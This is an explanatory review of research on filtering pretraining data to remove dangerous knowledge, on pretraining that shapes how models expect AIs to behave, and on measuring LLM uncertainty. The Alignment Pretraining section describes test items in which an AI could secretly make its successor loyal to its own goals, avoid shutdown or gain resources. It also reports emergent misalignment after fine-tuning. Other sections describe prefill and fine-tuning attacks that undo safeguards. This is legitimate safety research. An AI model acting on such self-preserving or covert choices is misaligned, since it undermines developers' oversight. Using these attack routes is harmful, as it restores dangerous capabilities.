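WMDP-Bio scores can overstate a model's knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy, while random guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered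 model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

The advantage of filtering is that the removed knowledge is hard to put back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke the circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models. Circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the model, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the material from scratch. Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an attacker could succeed with more text.

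O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability outside biology. They also tried to misinform the filtered models by adding documents with deliberately false biology to midtraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

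A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. That is less reassuring for agents that can search for and combine many documents on their own.

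### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is dangerous. Models can learn from short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They chose medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because even small models can learn it.

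To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B and found 600 features related to medicine. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features very strongly. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so it covers "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text in both directions. This helps because later words can show whether "virus", for example, refers to medicine or computer security.

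They then compared two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens in the input with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measure the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a model trained on filtered data with compute $C$ reaches a loss $\ell$ on medical text, and that an unfiltered model would need compute $C_0(\ell)$ to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

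$$s = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a large slowdown can correspond to a modest increase in loss. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 a loss 19% higher. The models' answers to medical exam questions are a clearer measure of the effect. With either token method, accuracy was close to chance on two medical exams, while scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

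Token removal also made medical knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford compared their largest models with one treated by RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's representations of a topic. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model, while the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The advantage from document filtering was much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies used different topics, filters and baselines.

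When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but the model then loses useful knowledge too. The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a much larger one might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

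### Why can removing toxic text backfire?

An insult mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, and the harm lies in how someone uses them, so a filter cannot cut out toxicity as it could a body of facts. For example, a user might ask for help with a message that sounds polite but will humiliate a classmate. A model trained only on kind messages may treat this as a request for politeness, while one trained on many cruel messages, and people's reactions to them, has some basis for recognising what the user wants.

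Rathi and Radford cite several studies that support this, including those by Longpre and colleagues (2024), Maini and colleagues (2025) and Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025). Models that saw less toxic text in pretraining wrote less of it, but they were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. Filtering can therefore improve a model's behaviour before post-training but also make post-training less effective.

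Rathi and Radford tested for the same problem with medicine, since a model that knows nothing about a topic could struggle to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused hardly any ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

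Their explanation is that refusing medical questions only requires the model to notice that the material is unfamiliar, whereas recognising toxicity requires it to tell apart uses of familiar words. In line with this, the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both topics could teach the model to refuse questions about either, but would find it hard to set different rules for each.

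Developers can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it, which keeps information about what harm looks like. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered some harmful text and had a model rewrite some of it in a safer form. They also inserted tags into unsafe training text and developed SafeBeam, which uses what the model learned from the tags to generate replies. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

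### Changing what a model expects an AI to do

The web contains many stories about AI systems that deceive or overthrow people, and technical papers about how they might do so. A pretrained model told that it is an AI assistant may draw on this text to predict what such an assistant would do. *Alignment Pretraining* calls the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment and tests for it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different portrayals of AI.

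Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always has some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

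Other language models wrote documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents include news reports, research papers and film plots. The researchers held out the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, for which no documents were written, to see whether the effect would generalise.

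They trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text filtered with a blocklist that removed most mentions of AI. They trained others on unfiltered text plus documents of one type, which made up about 1% of the tokens. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-training figures were measured with a system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

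| Pretraining data | Before post-training | Before, held-out questions | After post-training | After, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misalignment text added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Alignment text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
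| Alignment text added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This may be because many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, while the filtered data contained almost no such decisions. The filter was also crude. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many that merely mentioned machine learning, so the loss of stories about bad AIs may not fully explain the drop from 45% to 31%.

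The documents can also be added later. In another version, the researchers trained the finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them about aligned AIs. Misaligned choices fell to 1% before post-training and were at 9% after it. This version used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the one that received it throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model.

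The results for misalignment text are harder to explain. The model that received it throughout made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model before post-training but fewer afterwards (21% compared with 34%). *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training, as Kenneth Li and colleagues found for toxic text. However, the model that received misalignment text only in midtraining made misaligned choices 42% of the time after post-training, more than the unfiltered model.

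The two versions differ in both the timing and the amount of misalignment text, and the researchers trained each only once, so chance may also have affected the results. In another odd result, the misalignment rate of the model that received the text throughout fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of such text had not changed. The experiment supports adding examples of good behaviour, but it doesn't show that a developer would gain by deleting stories about dangerous AI.

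Adding alignment text throughout training also lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%. The paper describes the drop as minimal, which seems generous, since scores on two of the tests, covering everyday science and physical common sense, each fell by 11 points. Adding the text late in training lowered the average by two points. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be random.

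### How much do multiple-choice answers show about conduct?

The unfiltered model's 45% does not show that it leans towards misalignment, because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half of the time. A model that guessed on four questions out of five and chose the misaligned option on a quarter of the rest would also score 45%. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to be swayed by the order of the options, and the researchers averaged over both orders, which pulls such a model's score towards 50%. The model that received text about bad AIs in midtraining scored 67%, which is too high to be explained by guessing. This is the best evidence that such text can create a preference for misaligned actions.

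Choosing an answer is also different from acting on it. A model that has read thousands of documents in which AIs accept being shut down may have learned that this is the expected answer, without becoming more likely to accept shutdown during a long task. The effect also appears on held-out questions, so it extends beyond the particular situations in the documents, but those questions have the same format and come from the same field. The researchers say their models were too small for realistic tests with tools.

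They do offer some evidence that the test detects real misalignment. They fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which caused emergent misalignment. The models then chose the misaligned option much more often.

In the same experiment, models trained on alignment text also became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection. One model trained on text about aligned AIs throughout pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Ordinary fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions did less damage, leaving misalignment rates roughly where they were after post-training.

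The benefit also seems to depend on the documents resembling the test. The researchers added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI companion, but these worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance, but it suggests that showing a model of this size a generally good AI character isn't enough.

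Comparison with public models makes the practical benefit less clear. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option 8% of the time, Olmo 3 7B 13%, and the model trained on alignment text throughout 9%. The public models had different pretraining data and more extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning. Good post-training may therefore achieve much of what the added documents do, at least on this test. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that a better starting point could still help, because a model that begins post-training with bad goals might learn to hide them, but its experiments don't test this.

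### Is safe data enough?

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn to do harm even if every document in its training data is safe. To demonstrate this, they built MedSafetyWorld, a world of invented facts about which compounds cause which health outcomes. Stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure counts as unsafe.

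A small model was trained on data with all the unsafe statements removed. The data still included the fact that certain drugs cause harmful outcomes, and the model learned from harmless cases to work backwards from an outcome to a drug. Together, these let it name a drug that would cause a given harmful outcome. After post-training, it refused direct requests for harmful drugs, but it complied 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first words of its reply, and 43% of the time after further fine-tuning on harmless data. When the unsafe statements were rewritten as warnings instead of removed, these rates were higher, at 43% and 62%.

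Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both attack rates close to zero but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. *Deep Ignorance* avoided such a large drop because dangerous biology is a small part of what the web covers, whereas harmful outcomes are a large part of MedSafetyWorld. The demonstration also defines safe data generously, since its filter removed one way of stating the dangerous facts but left the facts themselves in place. It therefore shows a real problem for dual-use subjects such as pharmacology, where side effects are essential knowledge, but it doesn't show that removing the knowledge itself would fail.

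Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, teaches the model to check text as it goes. The method splits each pretraining document into passages of about 100 words, and a small safety classifier labels each passage as safe or as unsafe in a particular way. The label goes right after the passage. The document ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop writing after it labels a passage unsafe. The replies used in SFT have labels in the same format. SafeLM's tags, by contrast, appear at random positions and may come before the text they describe.

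Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in this way. Pretraining on the labels helped it catch 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for a model given the labels only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. SafeLM and an ordinary model both refused direct harmful requests almost every time. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both complied with more than 75% of such requests, while the model with safety reflections complied with 7%.

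That 7% depends on the developer's control over the model. Li and colleagues assumed that customers fine-tune it through the developer's service, so the developer can mix in about 30 of the original SFT examples and make every reply begin with a safety check. Without these two measures, the rate rose to 79.5%. Even fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems raised it from zero to 21%. Safety reflections may be useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but they give little protection once the weights are public. Filtering out knowledge gives more protection in that case, because it is much easier for an attacker to train away a habit of checking than to supply missing knowledge.

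### What do developers say they filter?

It is hard to tell from published reports how much of this research developers use. Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies do some basic data filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others. O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details about what the developer had filtered, how much it had filtered, what method it had used, or how it had checked the results.

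Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the open-weight model Beam learned from 23.8 trillion "diverse, curated, high-quality tokens" and that it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests while complying with 81.5% of harmless ones. But Beam also went through reinforcement learning for safety, so these rates don't isolate the effect of its pretraining data. They also don't measure whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning by someone who has downloaded the weights.

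## How is a language model's uncertainty measured?

Even a model trained on carefully chosen data will get questions it can't answer, and its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore try to give each answer an uncertainty score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The obvious starting point is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

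### Why isn't the probability of a sentence enough?

The probability of an answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s\mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. The model is certain of the claim, since every answer makes it, yet the most likely wording has a probability of only 40%. The probability of a wording therefore doesn't tell the user how much confidence the claim deserves.

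Length also distorts the figure. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a twenty-token answer 12%. A common remedy is to average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Averaging also doesn't account for alternative wordings.

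Other measures try to get at the claim behind the wording. They differ in the access and the amount of computation they need.

| Measure | Access needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One call, plus several sampled answers in the full version |
| Stated confidence | Text only | At most one call |
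| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several sampled answers and comparisons between them |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text only in a simpler version | About ten sampled answers and comparisons between them |
| Probes | Internal activations, and labelled answers for training | Almost none after training |

### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) measures a model's confidence by giving it a multiple-choice question about its own answer. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the model samples several answers. A second prompt lists them, repeats the most probable one and has the model label it (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "a". Because this is the probability of a single token, the wording of the answer affects the score much less. Adding up to 20 solved examples to the prompt improves the results but requires questions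 with known answers.

To measure stated confidence, the user asks the model how sure it is and takes the number in its reply as the score. This works with any chatbot. But the model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, and training can raise or lower the number without changing how accurate the model's answers are.

With both methods, the model that produced the answer also assesses it. A model that has learned a common misconception will probably rate the misconception as true.

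### Comparing several answers

A developer can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and check whether the answers agree. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations.

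Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, seven with one meaning and three with another. The Deg method averages the similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, and subtracts the result from one. If answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, the average is $(49+9)/100 = 0.58$ and the uncertainty is 0.42. A related method, EigV, treats the answers as a network with stronger links between similar answers and estimates the number of separate groups, which would be 2 here.

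Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed, puts the answers into groups and measures how evenly they are spread:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A language model judges this. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital, although "Paris" alone entails nothing.
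3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and take the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Where token probabilities are unavailable, the discrete version uses each group's share of the answers for $P(c\mid x)$. In the example, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61 \text{ nats.}$$

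If each wording is counted separately, ten differently worded answers have an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, whatever the answers mean. (A nat is the unit of entropy used with natural logarithms.) Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different.

A new answer needs to match only one member of a group to join it, so grouping doesn't require comparing every pair. The example takes 11 or 15 comparisons, depending on which meaning appears first. Each comparison checks entailment in both directions. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that semantic entropy takes 11 times as much computation as stated confidence with ten samples, and six times as much with five.

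The result depends on which answers the method treats as having the same meaning. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a likely confabulation, although the two dates were compatible.

Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into individual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. For each claim, they then averaged the semantic entropy of the answers across its questions.

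### Probing the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues used logistic regression on the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Because its training answers are labelled as correct or incorrect, a probe can learn to recognise errors that the model makes consistently. It may also learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. In their tests, probes performed worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. This is a serious drawback because developers most need a warning on unfamiliar questions.

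### Which measures work best?

Researchers usually test an uncertainty measure by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a measure can do well without being calibrated. For instance, a semantic entropy of 0.61 doesn't directly give the chance of an error.

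Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and simple maths problems. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over separate wordings and 0.687 for the probe. Discrete semantic entropy did about as well as the full version. In a smaller test on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, it also beat P(True) overall.

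These results made semantic entropy a standard baseline, but the models tested date from 2023. P(True) was already improving with model size then, so semantic entropy may not keep its lead on newer models.

Later comparisons differ on which measure is best. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school maths and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Deg and EigV did best overall, but results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models also got lower uncertainty estimates. This doesn't show that the estimates were better, since a larger model could be right more often or could just make the same mistakes more consistently.

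Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (*Why Don't You Know?*, 2026) found much smaller differences between measures on factual questions with one right answer. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as a system discards its most uncertain answers. A score of 0 means the measure does no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it does as well as knowing which answers are wrong. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589, EigV 0.580 and the plain probability of the answer 0.580. The closest equivalent of Farquhar and colleagues' entropy over wordings scored 0.561, so grouping by meaning still helped slightly.

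Stated confidence averaged 0.611, though this conceals a large difference between models. It scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Sampling seems more worthwhile for long answers than for short factual ones, where a developer may gain little from drawing ten samples. On open-ended questions about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that methods based on the meanings of sampled answers had the highest AUROC, while stated confidence was close to chance. It recommends P(True) as an alternative that takes less compute. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which tested models that process audio, also found that semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat measures based on token probabilities, although the ranking was less stable in some settings.

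### How grading errors distort the comparisons

To compute an AUROC, researchers must first decide which answers are right. Many studies do this automatically by measuring how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method used to judge correctness can change which uncertainty measure scores best.

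Random grading errors do little harm to comparisons between uncertainty measures. They affect every measure's AUROC in the same way, so the ranking stays the same on average. For example, if half of the answers are right and the grader misgrades 10% of all answers at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74.

The ranking of uncertainty measures can change if a measure has the same bias as the grader. In its usual form, ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap score, penalises extra words. With "Paris" as the reference, the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. Many studies count an answer as correct only if it scores at least 0.5, so they would mark the longer answer wrong. A sentence's probability also falls with length, so an uncertainty measure based on it would give the longer answer a higher uncertainty score and be credited with detecting an error, even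 though the answer is correct.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures on four datasets and four models, using seven methods to grade the models' answers. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive when grading relied on shared words or similar embeddings, but came last when LLMs judged the answers. The LLM judges also agreed most closely with human annotators, four of whom checked each of 450 answers.

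LLM judges favour long replies when they assess general quality, but they are less prone to this bias when they check an answer against a reference. However, Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as the judge and in the uncertainty measure could inflate the measure's score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that judges can give different verdicts when run again, and that most earlier studies ignored this randomness.

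*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for its refinement of semantic entropy on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for token entropy. A similar concern applies to this result. The method groups answers by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the grading also uses embeddings to decide whether an answer is close enough to the reference to count as right. If the embeddings misrepresent an answer, the error could affect both the uncertainty score and the grade, so the lead may be overstated. Farquhar and colleagues checked their automatic grading against human judgements, which makes their result less vulnerable to this problem.

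### Questions with more than one right answer

Most benchmarks use questions with a single right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that current measures work only because of this. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution over answers and $p$ for the model's distribution, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

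The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If there is only one right answer, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. If the model gives no answer a probability above 50%, the right answer has at most 50% too, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A widely spread distribution therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high when the distribution is narrow, because the model may be confidently wrong, but Tomov and colleagues prove that this must be rare for a model that is accurate on average and often confident.

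Entropy does not track epistemic uncertainty when a question has several right answers. One of the paper's questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. The paper estimates the true distribution as 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has an entropy of 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers, but an epistemic uncertainty of only about 0.004. A model that says oxygen 98% of the time and each of the others 1% has a lower entropy, 0.11, but a much higher epistemic uncertainty, about 2.2.

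No other calculation based only on $p$ can solve this problem. For any distribution a model produces, the true distribution might be identical, in which case there is no epistemic uncertainty, or it might put all its probability on the model's least likely answer. Ensembles have the same problem. If three models each put all their probability on a different component of the fire triangle, their disagreement is as high as it can be, even though their average is almost exactly right.

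To test this, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. They estimated the true answer distributions by counting how often Wikipedia links each answer to the subject of the question. They measured how often each method ranked two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 again means chance. The table gives the range across six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The ensemble combined one model from each family.

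| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many measures ranked the cases worse than chance. The probes did poorly even though Tomov and colleagues trained them to predict epistemic uncertainty directly. But the theorems don't cover probes, so a better probe might still succeed.

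These results depend on a demanding definition of knowledge. If a user asks for one component of the fire triangle, a model that always names oxygen is always correct. Tomov and colleagues' measure still assigns it high epistemic uncertainty because its answers don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia, which the user has no reason to care about. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach those frequencies with unlimited data.

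Goloburda and colleagues' study is closer to what such a user needs because it accepts any valid answer. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another has several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks necessary information, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for some of the 16 methods, averaged over five models. The ambiguous questions are mixed with single-answer ones because a good measure must distinguish between them.

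| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer or ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every measure got worse when questions had several right answers or were missing a detail. Several right answers make the uncertainty look too high, because if a model knows $N$ equally good answers, each has a probability of only $1/N$, and repeated samples will disagree even though all of them are right. When a detail was missing, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered on that basis, often consistently and with high probability, which made their uncertainty look too low.

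The scores remained well above zero, so the measures were still useful for deciding which answers to discard. This result is milder than Tomov and colleagues' near-random rankings, probably because recognising a wrong answer is easier than estimating how far a model's whole distribution is from the truth. But a single score can't show whether the system should look something up, ask the user a question or give one of several good answers. Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering and left out models that reason at length before answering.

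### What if the model is consistently wrong?

Comparing samples can reveal only errors that vary between them. If a model has learned a misconception from its training data, it will repeat that misconception in every sample, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to detect such errors. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) goes further, arguing that using most current methods as safeguards is a category error because they measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

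The criticism is right about what these methods compute, but consistency can still be evidence of correctness. Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.790 shows that consistency and correctness often went together in the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested. They also point out that a probe can in principle detect consistent errors, but that semantic entropy still outperformed their probe. This suggests that many of the errors were arbitrary. That may not be true of newer models, because if better training mostly removes arbitrary errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will be consistent.

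Karimi and colleagues try to catch some of these cases by raising the uncertainty score when a group of answers looks fragile, for example because its members are not very similar. In their invented example, a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine samples out of ten and Canberra in one. Their basic score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.55, just under the threshold of 0.58 above which the system declines to answer. The adjustment raises it to 0.62, so the system doesn't give the wrong answer. The adjusted score is

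$$\hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1+(\lambda-1)u}$$

where $u$ is the basic score and $\lambda \geq 1$ grows with fragility. If all ten samples form a single group that says Sydney, $u$ is zero and so is $\hat u$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The adjustment can help when a few samples disagree, but it can't detect a unanimous error.

When a model's sampled answers all share the same wrong meaning, any warning of the error has to come from another source. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) looked for signals at four points in a model's computation: the updates that components in each layer add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities it determines, and the resulting distribution over meanings. Each step between these points can discard information. For example, converting the hidden state into token probabilities removes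 its overall scale, and grouping answers by meaning removes their wording.

Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. They started with features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added features from earlier in the computation. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of open-ended factual questions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

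| Features used | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Also component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The sampled meanings contained most of the usable signal. Hidden states added a little on the open-ended questions, and component updates added almost nothing beyond that. The gains from hidden states were smaller for the other two models, a Llama model and the version of Qwen without instruction training. Existing measures, which mostly don't learn from labelled answers, scored no better than the classifiers and often worse, though semantic entropy captured most of the signal in the meanings.

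On the Qwen model, hidden states helped most with confident errors, which sampling misses. Liang and colleagues give the example of a maths question where a very small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. However, the classifiers became less accurate as the model's confidence rose, whichever features they used. They also needed labelled answers, so a probe can learn to recognise the errors only if someone knows the correct answers to enough similar questions.

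## Why do trained models become overconfident, and can training correct it?

Token probabilities and stated confidence are the easiest signs of a model's uncertainty to obtain, and both depend on how developers trained the model. Pretraining tends to make token probabilities well calibrated, but later training stages often undo this. Stated confidence is usually too high unless developers specifically train the model to state it accurately.

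### How preference training affects calibration

The pretraining loss is higher the less probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this favours calibration. If a model gave too much probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so successful training should already have made that correction.

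In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. After reinforcement learning, the match was noticeably worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint the two plots that show this.

The RLHF objective can make a model overconfident even if the reward model is accurate, because the optimal policy under this objective turns a modest preference into near certainty. If a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% before RLHF, and 60% of people prefer A, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives A a probability of 99%.

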